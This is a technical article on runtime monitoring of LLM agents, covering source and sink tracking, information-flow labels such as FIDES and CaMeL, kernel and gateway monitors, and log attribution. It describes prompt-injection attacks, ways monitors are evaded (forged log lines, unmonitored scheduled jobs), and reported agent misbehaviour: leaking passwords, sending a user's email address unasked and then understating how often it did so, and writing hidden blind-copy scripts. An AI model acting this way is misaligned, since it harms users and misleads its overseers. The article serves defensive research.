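# Runtime monitoring of LLM agents: tracking data sources, tracing tokens and checking outbound actions

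## What a runtime monitor for an AI agent has to decide

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it receives. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools that let it read email, search the web or query a database, and then send messages, change files or call other services. A runtime monitor is software that inspects each of these actions while the agent works and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm it. Outbound actions, which send data beyond the people and systems the user trusts, need the most care because nobody can take back a sent message.

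### The agent loop and the way into it

In an example adapted from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an office assistant to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to her manager. One of those emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant works through the request as follows.

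1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a context: the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool, here `read_emails` and `send_email`.
2. The model produces a request to call `read_emails`. It cannot run the tool itself. It only writes text in a format that the harness recognises.
3. The harness runs the call and appends the emails, including the stranger's, to the context.
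4. The model processes the longer context and produces a request to call `send_email`, with a recipient and a body.
5. The harness runs that call as well and appends the result. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer for the user.

Costa and colleagues stress that the application, not the model, is responsible for executing or declining a requested call. The natural point for a monitor to act is therefore after the model requests a call such as `send_email` and before the harness executes it.

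Security researchers call the two ends of such a run a source and a sink. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain content an attacker controls, and a sink as any tool whose use may have an effect that matters for security. For example, `read_emails` and a web search are sources, while `send_email` and a command that executes code are sinks. A monitor that also protects secrets has to treat every point where data enters the context as a source, because it must track the user's own confidential files too. Some tools are both sources and sinks. A web search brings in untrusted text, and someone outside can see the query.

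The stranger's sentence is an indirect prompt injection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for malicious instructions that an attacker places in the agent's environment, such as in a web page or a document, and that the agent then retrieves and may carry out. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that this works because the model reads the user's request and the attacker's text in one context, as the same kind of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The slides also cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which a single email made Microsoft Copilot send out files.

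Real attacks have become subtler than the sentence in the example. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like routine correspondence about a restructuring, but its action items state that the assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails. According to OpenAI, filters that classify inputs as malicious or harmless do not usually catch such messages, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, the model will follow some planted instructions,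 and the check on the action has to work even then.

### Three questions about one email

Suppose the harness now has a pending `send_email` call. Whether to run it depends on three questions: where the data in it came from (its origin), which inputs shaped its wording (its influences), and whether the user wanted it (her intent). Many defences address only one of these questions, but even in this small example, answering one does not settle the others.

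| The call | Origin of the data | What shaped the words | Did the user want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary, to the manager | Partly from outside senders | The request and the project emails | Yes |
| A summary that leaves out a missed deadline, to the manager | Colleagues' genuine emails | The stranger's email, which asked for the omission | It looks that way |
| An accurate summary, to a client with the manager's first name | Colleagues' genuine emails | The request and the project emails | No |
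| The top email, to the stranger's address | The mailbox, with an address from the stranger's email | The stranger's email | No |

A monitor that checks only whether the data came from trusted people would refuse the accurate summary, even though the user asked for it, and would allow the one addressed to the client. Costa and colleagues encounter the same kind of refusal with a strict policy that treats a tool call as safe only if the model produced it from trusted inputs. A plain agent that reads three emails and forwards a summary violates this policy whether or not there is an attack.

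The summary with the missing deadline is a harder case. Every sentence in it traces back to a colleague, the recipient is correct, and the user asked for a summary. A monitor would find the stranger's role only by asking what influenced the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own design, FIDES, where an email could still instruct the model that writes the summary to return an empty one.

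Knowing what influenced an action is also not enough to determine whether the action was right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish influence from support in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the summary sent to the client, all the influences are legitimate, but the result is still wrong.

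### Planted text, mistakes and goals nobody set

Harmful outbound actions have at least three different causes, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

Planted text has had the most attention, and it need not contain an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate kind of attack, such as a false value that an attacker supplies for a financial parameter. In the Project X case, the stranger might simply write that the manager has a new address. A filter looking for commands would find none, and an agent that believed the email would send the summary to the attacker.

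An agent can also make a mistake without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note in their threat model that models misread users' intentions and make needless tool calls even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can be just as bad. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. A smaller but better documented case appears in OhmyNews' *"당신 이메일, 외부에 넘겼다" AI 정보 유출의 피해자가 됐다*, where a Korean reporter describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find research papers and download free copies. The agent put the reporter's email address into a call to an outside search service, unasked, and afterwards disclosed that it had done so once. The reporter checked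 the logs and found about forty such calls, including calls to two databases that do not require an address but serve requests faster if given one. Because an agent's account of what it sent can be wrong, as it was here, a monitor has good reason to work from the recorded calls.

A third cause is an agent that pursues something nobody asked for. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI published about an internal research model. During reinforcement training (learning by trial and reward), the model was asked to write a document on health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the harness compressed the context to save space. The model then looked for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it didn't find one, it wrote scripts that would add an unauthorised blind-copy recipient to outgoing mail.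 In its reasoning, it called this recipient an "attacker", and it carried on even after seeing the real task again. According to OpenAI, the scripts never ran and no mail was sent. The case is weak evidence that the model had a settled aim, and it may equally show confusion after a bad summary. This distinction matters less for monitoring than for development, because the dangerous step in either case is adding a recipient the user did not choose.

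### What labels and intent checks can reach

A label is a tag on a piece of data. An integrity label records whether people the user does not trust may have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa and colleagues turn each kind of label into a rule for the harness. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are labeled "trusted". The confidentiality rule allows a call that sends data only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

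The integrity rule works against planted text because an untrusted person wrote it, but it doesn't prevent releases caused by the model's mistakes or by goals nobody set. Suppose colleagues wrote every email about Project X and the model picks the client's address by mistake. Everything in the context is trusted, so the call is labeled trusted too, and the harness sends the summary. Even a file of passwords has the highest integrity, so its presence in the context would not block the call. Costa and colleagues observe that when a system enforces only the integrity rule, confidential data can leave only from a trusted context, so one may assume the release was intentional. That assumption is fair when the concern is attackers, but it fails for mistakes and for goals nobody set, because a trusted context shows only that no outsider caused the release.

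The confidentiality rule applies whatever the reason for the call. The client is not among the permitted readers of the project emails, so the harness refuses to send the client the summary, whether a stranger suggested the address, the model confused two names, or the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The harness also blocks a blind copy to an unapproved address, provided that the monitor can see the final list of recipients. If a script adds the recipient later, a monitor that watches only `send_email` may never see it. The rule does not prevent harm that involves no disclosure, such as the summary with the missing deadline. It also needs labels that match what people want. Costa and colleagues suggest, as a reasonable default, that the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, but then a manager whom nobody copied in cannot receive the summary that the user requested.

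An intent check compares the proposed call with the user's request, so it too can catch a bad call whatever the cause. The request names the manager, so the check can stop a call that names somebody else. But requests are often loose. In OpenAI's example, the user told the agent to check every source that could supply information about a new employee process, and the attacker's email presented submitting an employee's details as a step in such a process. A judge comparing the two could plausibly approve the call. Confidentiality labels and intent checks can therefore address all three causes, but how much they catch depends on how good the labels and the judgement are.

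### Explicit and implicit flow

To determine which inputs shaped an action, a monitor has to distinguish explicit flows from implicit ones. In an explicit flow, content from the source appears in the result, either copied word for word or rewritten. In an implicit flow, the source affects the agent's decision to produce something, but its content doesn't appear in what the agent produces. Cai and colleagues define both kinds of flow in terms of causal contribution.

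One call can contain both explicit and implicit flows. When the agent sends the top email to the stranger, the address is an explicit flow because it comes directly from the planted sentence. The planted sentence affects the body only implicitly, by causing the agent to select text from another email, so a search of the body for the stranger's words would find nothing. Secrets can also leak implicitly. If an agent visits a certain web page only when the mailbox mentions a merger, the page's owner learns about the merger from the visit, even though the agent sent no text from any email.

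Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) assigns every object to a security class and specifies which classes information may flow between. A value computed from objects *a* and *b* belongs to the least restrictive class that covers both, and classes ordered this way form a lattice. Denning's example of an implicit flow is the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0". If *b* was not zero beforehand, anyone who inspects *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought this kind of tracking to Android phones. It labelled private data such as location where it entered an app, carried the labels through program variables, files and messages between apps, and logged labelled data that left over the network. Passing labels on to derived data is called taint tracking. In 30 popular apps,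 TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions and showed that 15 apps sent users' locations to advertising servers. It slowed a processor benchmark by 14%. It followed only explicit flows, and Enck and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious app could evade it through implicit ones. They also judged 37 of the 105 flagged transmissions clearly legitimate, so even with accurate tracking, a person still had to work out what the user would have wanted.

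TaintDroid could be accurate because a program consists of operations with known effects. When a program adds two variables and stores the sum, the tracker can record which variables the result depends on. No such operation is visible when a model summarizes a colleague's message "we will miss the March date" as "delivery moves to the second quarter". Searching for matching text also fails, because the summary keeps the information in different words. The model's decisions are hidden too. According to Cai and colleagues, its branching happens inside its neural network weights, where no if-statement marks the point where the stranger's email made a difference. Tracking the computer's memory through the model's arithmetic would not help much, because the calculation mixes the whole context into nearly every word of the output, and the tracker would end up marking everything.

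Designers have responded in two main ways. FIDES leaves the imprecision in place and gives the model's response the labels of everything the model read, so one untrusted email in the context makes the whole summary untrusted. NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, looks for similar meaning and tests whether the action would still have occurred without the suspect source. This can identify the responsible email, but only with some degree of confidence.

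## Recording where data enters and where it leaves

A monitor can analyze only recorded events, whether it propagates labels as FIDES does or tests for causes as NeuroTaint does. If the log omits one of the Project X emails or a connection that a script opened, no later analysis can recover it. To build a usable record, a developer has to decide where to observe the agent, which tools count as sources and sinks, and which entries to trust.

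### Where to observe the agent

Many agent frameworks offer callbacks, which are functions that the harness runs whenever it calls the model or a tool. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records runs at points like these instead of asking each agent to describe its own execution. The software stores every operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time, a status and a link to the operation that led to it. For Project X, the trace would hold one span for `read_emails` with the emails it returned, one for the model call that followed, and one for `send_email` with its recipient and body. But the trace doesn't show what happens inside a tool. If the agent writes a script and then executes it, the callback records the command but not what the script does.

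A gateway is a proxy between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. It receives each request in full and can refuse it. It misses requests that take another route, such as those to a tool server that the harness starts on the same machine, or those that a script sends over its own network connection.

The third place is the operating-system kernel, which carries out file accesses and network connections for every program on the machine. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to the kernel. These also cover scripts and child processes, but they record file paths and network addresses, whereas a callback would record an email and its recipient. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to restore the missing meaning by also capturing the agent's encrypted traffic with the model and using a second language model to help match the two streams.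 *AgentLoupe* (2026) moves the matching into the kernel, where it generates identifiers that link system events to the model interaction that led to them.

| Observation point | What it records when the assistant sends the summary | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks in the harness | The tool's name, its arguments and the session so far | What a tool or script does once it is running |
| Gateway for tool traffic | The full request, if it passes through the gateway | Local tools and direct connections |
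| Kernel | The process, the files it opened and the address it contacted | The message text, the tool call behind it, and actions that stay in the harness's memory |

A kernel monitor can also enforce rules. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to processes, files and connections and passes them on as one affects another. It can therefore apply a rule such as "data read from this password file must not reach the network", even when a script reads the file and a different program sends the data. It added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads and up to 8.4% to that of a kernel compilation. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it can detect that a process read the password file before opening a connection, but not whether the data it sent contained the password.

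### How much of an agent's activity a control checks

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measure how much these gaps matter. They list fifteen paths by which a model's decision can take effect, from an ordinary tool call over HTTP to a job the agent gives to the system's scheduler. They compare eight deployments, one with no controls and seven with controls at a gateway, inside the harness, in both, or in the kernel. An action counts as checked if it crosses a point where the control evaluates it, as prevented if something else, such as a network filter, blocks it, and as bypassed if neither happens.

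On paper, a gateway alone checks one of the fifteen paths, and the harness's own permission system checks five. A kernel control could check thirteen. Five paths bypass every design below the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness process performs directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs left with a scheduler
- processes that outlive the call that started them
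- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Scripts like the blind-copy ones in OpenAI's case could run as scheduled jobs or background processes, and then neither the harness nor a gateway would check them.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of fifteen actions through a real harness, without a language model, so that every run was identical. Each run began with an action that the policy had to refuse, and measurement started only after the control had refused it and logged the refusal. A separate kernel sensor called Tracee recorded what happened. The researchers checked the control's log against this record and accepted a reported denial if the kernel showed no sign of the action. The systems tested included ActPlane, two harnesses (Pi and OpenClaw) and two gateways, one of them from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

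Pi's permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls in the set. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes, direct connections and access to credentials, took effect with no policy check. ActPlane checked seven of those eight, allowing six and killing one new process. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message sent by a protocol it did not cover. On these counts, the two approaches together would have checked fourteen of the fifteen actions, though none of the eight designs combines them. Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gave more detail about each call but no extra coverage.

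These runs exercise only four of the fifteen paths, so the rest of the comparison depends on the paper's analysis. A path can also count as "checked" even if the control made the wrong decision. Kernel enforcement is still awkward to deploy, as ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that the team tried.

### A source and sink policy for the Project X assistant

A policy defines what the events recorded at an observation point mean. NeuroTaint starts with a default list of sources and sinks for common tools, which users can extend. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first separates tools that retrieve data from tools that act, then divides the retrieval tools by who controls the data. In an email client, it treats the contact list and the user's drafts as trusted because the client manages them internally. This works only if outsiders cannot write to them. If the client automatically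 adds every sender to the address book, the stranger from the Project X example becomes a trusted contact.

For sinks, *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a registry that belongs to the host, the software that runs the agent. Each entry sets a destination's trust level and the maximum sensitivity of the data it may receive. By default, a destination with no entry is untrusted and may receive only data of normal sensitivity. An operation with several recipients must declare all of them, so checking only the manager's address is not enough if the email also blind-copies someone else. Mailing lists are harder to check because the mail server may expand the list after the check.

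If the assistant also had a contact list, web search and the ability to run scripts, its policy could look like this:

| Tool | Role | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails` | Untrusted source | Each email separately, with its sender, recipients and message number |
| `get_contacts` | Trusted source, if only the user can add entries | Each entry and the date the user added it |
| `web_search` | Sink for the query, untrusted source for the results | The query, the service contacted and each result |
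| `send_email` | Sink | Every direct, copied and blind-copied address, the body and the attachments |
| `run_script` | Source and sink | The command, plus the files, processes and connections that follow from it |

Untrusted data can also enter an agent without a tool call. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) counts the user's instructions, stored memory and the model's own outputs among the possible sources of untrusted information. For example, a user might paste a stranger's email into a request, which gives the agent the same text that `read_emails` would have returned.

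The policy describes whole tools, so it can't distinguish the steps inside one. Suppose a developer replaces several of these tools with a single `prepare_update`, which reads the mailbox, looks up the client in a database and posts a summary. The harness now records one call and one result. Listing the tool only as a source leaves the post out of the record, and listing it only as a sink leaves out the emails and client data that went into the post. A smaller version of the problem arises when `read_emails` joins three emails into one block of text, because the harness can no longer link the stranger's sentence to its sender.

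Cai and colleagues record the individual reads and writes inside a tool where they can observe them, and otherwise label the whole call conservatively. A conservative label for `prepare_update` would treat every call as if it read untrusted mail and the client's records, and sent something out. This is safe, but it restricts harmless updates as much as leaks. Kernel monitoring helps a little because it shows that the tool contacted the database, but it doesn't show which client the tool looked up. If the developer controls the tool, it is better to make it log its own reads and writes, or to split it up again.

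### What the host observed and what the agent reported

Even a complete log may not show which request an action belonged to. Suppose the user asks for the Project X summary and, a minute later, asks the same agent to prepare a client's invoice. The log then mixes mailbox reads, file reads and messages from both jobs. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs are not enough, in general, to match actions to requests. They call each grant of authority from a user to an agent a delegation. If no log field depends on the delegation, different assignments of the same events to the two jobs produce identical logs.

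One proposed remedy is a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. The gateway issues the identifier itself and ties it to the user who logged in. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the new delegation links to its parent, so an investigator can still collect everything that followed from one request.

The scheme separates gateway-bound fields from agent-provided fields. Gateway-bound fields record what the gateway observed or established itself: the authenticated user, the agent instance, the time, the tool it contacted and the delegation. Agent-provided fields record what the agent reported about its work, such as a task label. If the two conflict, the gateway's value takes precedence, and the log may keep the conflict as a warning sign. If an action arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as "unbound/unknown" rather than inferring one. Without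 this separation, a compromised agent could attribute its own actions to another user's request.

The same division is useful for the Project X email. The host can observe that three emails entered the context and that the agent sent a message to a certain address. The agent's note that it used only the two emails from colleagues is a self-report, as is its explanation for choosing the recipient. Given the Korean reporter's experience, it makes sense to store such statements separately from the host's observations.

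Mishra and Sharad tested the alternatives on simulated workloads. Grouping events by their trace identifiers recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when the agent ran subtasks in parallel, and 4% when it often retried failed steps. In a third workload, where traces happened to match delegations, it recovered all the events. The gateway scored perfectly throughout, but only because its records already contained the correct answer, so the experiment mainly shows how badly guessing can fail. In a small deployment, the extra fields added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

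The gateway's log is authoritative only for traffic that passes through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad argue that gaps are still detectable, because an investigator can compare the log with a list of the tools that should appear in it. However, a tool missing from the log may have been idle. Its absence is strong evidence that it was not used only if the network forces all traffic through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad accept that claims of completeness need forced routing or some other way to detect gaps.

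### False entries in a genuine record

An attacker can corrupt a record without changing the log file, by supplying a false statement that the harness records accurately and the monitor then treats as fact. Digital signatures and protected storage can reveal later changes to an entry, but not that the statement was false when it was recorded.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Runtime verification checks a log against rules that are written in a formal logic and can refer to earlier events as well as the current one. The team replayed logs from two public collections through an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agents. One collection, AgentDojo, contains runs in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions. The other, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each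 made of tool calls that look harmless individually.

Each of the first five rules required an approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, which is too many for automatic blocking. Checking for an earlier approval made almost no difference here, because the logs contain hardly any approvals. AgentDojo has none in 6,899 runs, since the user writes one message at the start and can't approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged nearly every payment or export, and Kekatos and colleagues concede that a list of keywords would have done the same.

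A more specific rule used provenance. It allowed a bank transfer only to a payee who had already appeared in the account data:

∀*p*: transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*)

Here *p* is any payee and ◆ means "at some earlier point in the log". Compared with flagging every transfer that lacked an approval, this rule cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%. A similar rule for email, which accepted only recipients from earlier directory-style entries, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The GPT-4o false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless email runs, but false alarms also fell significantly when harmless runs were pooled across models.

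The team then attacked the record by adding one line to the text available in each flagged run. The line named the attacker's account or address in the format of a genuine entry. With it, the monitor classified the recipient as known in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs and 99% of the 203 flagged email runs. Mentioning the same recipient in ordinary prose had no effect. The predicate, the part of the rule that decides whether a recipient is known, had checked the format of the text but not who wrote it.

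Kekatos and colleagues propose four requirements for a hardened rule:

1. Provenance must come from a trusted tool's result, such as an account or directory service, and not from message text.
2. A trusted contact must date from before the session.
3. An approval must apply to the exact payee and amount.
4. A new payee needs explicit confirmation.

They could test only the first, because the logs lack the fields the others need. They also had to make it more precise, because the email rule already ignored everything except tool results and still failed when the planted line looked like a tool result. In the tested version, a value counts as known only if it was returned in response to a lookup the agent had issued. With this change, none of the planted lines succeeded, and detection and false alarms did not change.

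The planted lines in this test were not a response to any lookup, which makes them easier to exclude than the stranger's email in the Project X example. That email arrives in the response to `read_emails`, a call the agent did make. For the rule to help there, the monitor would have to accept addresses from the contact list and ignore addresses in the body of a message. The rule would then again depend on the source policy and on who can write to the contact list. Kekatos and colleagues exclude attackers who can forge a matching lookup or who control the tool that answers it.

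The weak and hardened rules gave identical results when there was no attack, so a developer testing only on ordinary logs could not have told them apart. The difference depended on information that most logs do not keep. Kekatos and colleagues therefore propose recording twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before, the state after, and a trust domain, which records how far to trust the place the data came from. They note that the harness has all twelve when it calls a tool. They also examined a third collection, R-Judge, and found that none of the three records the time, the session, the approval identifier, the two states or the trust domain.

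## Labelling data by source and carrying the labels through a run

Once the harness records each Project X email separately, it can label each one and pass the label on to whatever the model derives from it. Information-flow control means allowing or refusing an action according to the labels on the data that reaches it. Ordinary code makes this decision, so persuasive wording in an email cannot sway it. However, labels become more restrictive as data mixes, so an agent that reads from many sources soon loses permission to do much of its work.

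### How labels combine

Labels are ordered so that if *a* ⊑ *b*, data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. For integrity, Costa and colleagues use two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. For confidentiality, the simplest version has public (L) and secret (H), with L ⊑ H. The join of two labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that covers both, as in Denning's lattice. A text that draws on trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted, and one that draws on public and secret data is secret.

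Two levels are too coarse for email, where the question is usually who may read a message. A confidentiality label can instead be the set of permitted readers, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, but only A and B may read another. For a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {A, B} = {A, B, C} ∩ {A, B} = {A, B}

C is not allowed to receive the summary, since it could reveal something from the second document. A label with fewer readers is higher. An integrity label can likewise be the set of people who may have written the data. The join of two integrity labels is their union, because anyone who wrote one part may have shaped the whole. Each piece of data carries one label of each kind, and the harness joins the two kinds separately. *APPA* (2026), another design of this type, intersects the sets of readers and keeps the lower of two trust levels.

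Suppose both colleagues copied the manager in on their Project X emails, and the stranger wrote only to the user. If the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, only the user may read all three. Under these rules, the manager could receive a summary of the colleagues' emails, but not one that also draws on the stranger's email, even though it is probably the least sensitive message in the mailbox.

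### A FIDES run without hidden data

FIDES, Microsoft's 2025 design, applies these rules inside the agent loop. Its simplest version runs the Project X task as follows.

1. The harness labels the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public.
2. The model requests `read_emails`. Reading has no consequences that the policy restricts, so the harness runs the call.
3. The tool returns the emails with labels in a metadata field. One label can cover the whole result, or each field, such as a subject or a body, can have its own.
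4. The harness appends the emails to the context. The label of the context is the join of the labels of all its messages, so it is now untrusted and readable only by the user.
5. The model requests `send_email`. FIDES cannot tell which messages shaped the request, so it gives the call and each of its arguments the label of the whole context.
6. The harness compares these labels with the policy for `send_email` before it runs anything.

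The policy sets a maximum label π for the call and for each argument. In the notation of Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a call to tool *f* with label ℓ, whose arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, may run only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*.

The developer decides how to combine the integrity and confidentiality rules for each tool. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, sending an email required either that the model had chosen the call in a trusted context or that every recipient was a permitted reader. Transferring money or deleting an email always required a trusted context. Adding participants to a calendar event required both conditions.

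In this run `send_email` fails both rules because the context is untrusted and the manager is not a permitted reader. The harness blocks the honest summary for the same reasons it would block the stranger's request to forward the top email.

### The same email with its text in variables

FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails out of the model's context. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the context's, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The same task then takes three calls:

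1. `read_emails(number=3)` returns the name `#read_emails_0`, and the context stays trusted.
2. `query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)` passes the emails to a quarantined model, a separate model call that has no tools. Its summary goes into a new variable, `#query_llm_0`, which inherits the labels of the emails.
3. `send_email(to=manager, body=#query_llm_0)` refers to the summary by name. The harness fills in the text and its labels just before the policy check.

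The main model, which Costa and colleagues call the planner, has chosen both the tool and the recipient without reading any of the emails. The call is therefore trusted even though the message body is not, and the harness sends the message. The stranger's instruction reached only the quarantined model, which can write a misleading summary but cannot send anything. The policy could rule out misleading summaries only by requiring a trusted body, and then the user would get no summary of outside email.

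The manager is still not a permitted reader of the summary. The email goes out only because the policy accepts a trusted context as an alternative, which is called robust declassification. If the developer had required both conditions, hiding the text would not have let the email through.

The split between a planner with tools and a reader without them comes from Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023. FIDES adds labels, so it hides only data that would restrict the context. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead lets the model that reads untrusted data keep its tools, because the labels restrict what that model can call afterwards.

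### What the AgentDojo percentages measure

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using its 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated environments: office work, travel, banking and Slack. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The policy check therefore stops the attacks, and the variables let the agent do useful work that the check would otherwise block.

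The zero comes from a manual review in which Costa and colleagues discounted three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successful. Across the designs, they set aside cases where the harness had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the planted text changed only what the agent wrote, such as a recommendation to visit a certain place. The labels were also unusually good because the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, information that a developer protecting a real mailbox does not have.

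In the paper's best-known results, FIDES's task completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent's with GPT-4o, 16 points higher with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and only 6.3 points lower when the checks are off. The table gives the underlying completion rates without attacks, as an unweighted average of the four environments.

| Design | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
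| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic agent with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The figures of 8 and 16 compare the last two rows. FIDES completed about a fifth more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and over a third more with o1. In the travel environment, however, the basic agent did better than FIDES under enforcement with both models. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaves, so hiding data added complexity without any benefit.

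The 6.3-point drop is the difference between the first two rows and holds only for o1. With GPT-4o the same drop was almost 24 points, mostly because GPT-4o used the variables and the quarantined model inconsistently. The full loss from protection is the gap between an unprotected basic agent and FIDES with its checks on, about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. Both models date from 2024, and o1's smaller loss suggests that newer models would lose less, though some of the loss comes from the tasks themselves.

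### When the next step depends on what an email says

A task is data-independent if the same sequence of calls works whatever the data contains. For example, a planner can name every step of summarising three emails for the manager in advance. A task is data-dependent if the steps needed vary with the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A planner that is given only `#read_emails_0` cannot determine whether to create the event.

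The planner could open the variable, but then the context would become untrusted and the harness would block the calendar call. FIDES lets the planner instead ask the quarantined model for a true-or-false answer on whether there is a meeting request. Constrained decoding enforces this format by preventing the model from producing any word that does not fit it. The planner then opens only that answer. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the event details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

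The answer is still untrusted, because a stranger can make it true by asking for a meeting. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can hold, with a true-or-false value below a choice from a fixed list, and free text at the top. A developer can then write a policy that accepts an untrusted true-or-false value in a trusted decision, since one bit is too small to hold an instruction. An attacker who controls that bit can still do harm if, for example, it decides whether to pay an invoice. In the calendar example, the sender also chooses the date and the participants, because they come from the email. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo runs, so the results above do not measure how well typed answers work.

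Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. The harness can't distinguish this from a prompt injection, and Costa and colleagues count the resulting refusals as intended. In one banking run, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw the amounts but not the descriptions, which were in variables, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored this as a success and the run broke no rule, but the agent had decided without seeing the descriptions, which would have settled whether the payment was suspicious.

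The remaining option is to ask the user to endorse the data, which means relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can request endorsement before opening a variable. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Unlike FIDES, Prudentia also gives the planner the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid opening variables it does not need.

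Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based designs because they compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would have to ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, the same agent with labels needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. Without any approvals, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals and FIDES 37, though Prudentia's completion rate was slightly lower.

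These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves each request correctly. That is harder with endorsement, because a user who approves a payment can check its recipient and amount, while a user who endorses a long email vouches for every sentence in it, including any that the planner may later treat as an instruction. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work and note that people who see too many of them start approving them without reading.

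### CaMeL and plans written in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses a planner to turn the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. For Project X, the program would read the emails, have a quarantined model summarise them and send the result to the manager. Because the program is already fixed, the stranger's email can change the text of the summary but cannot add a step or replace the recipient.

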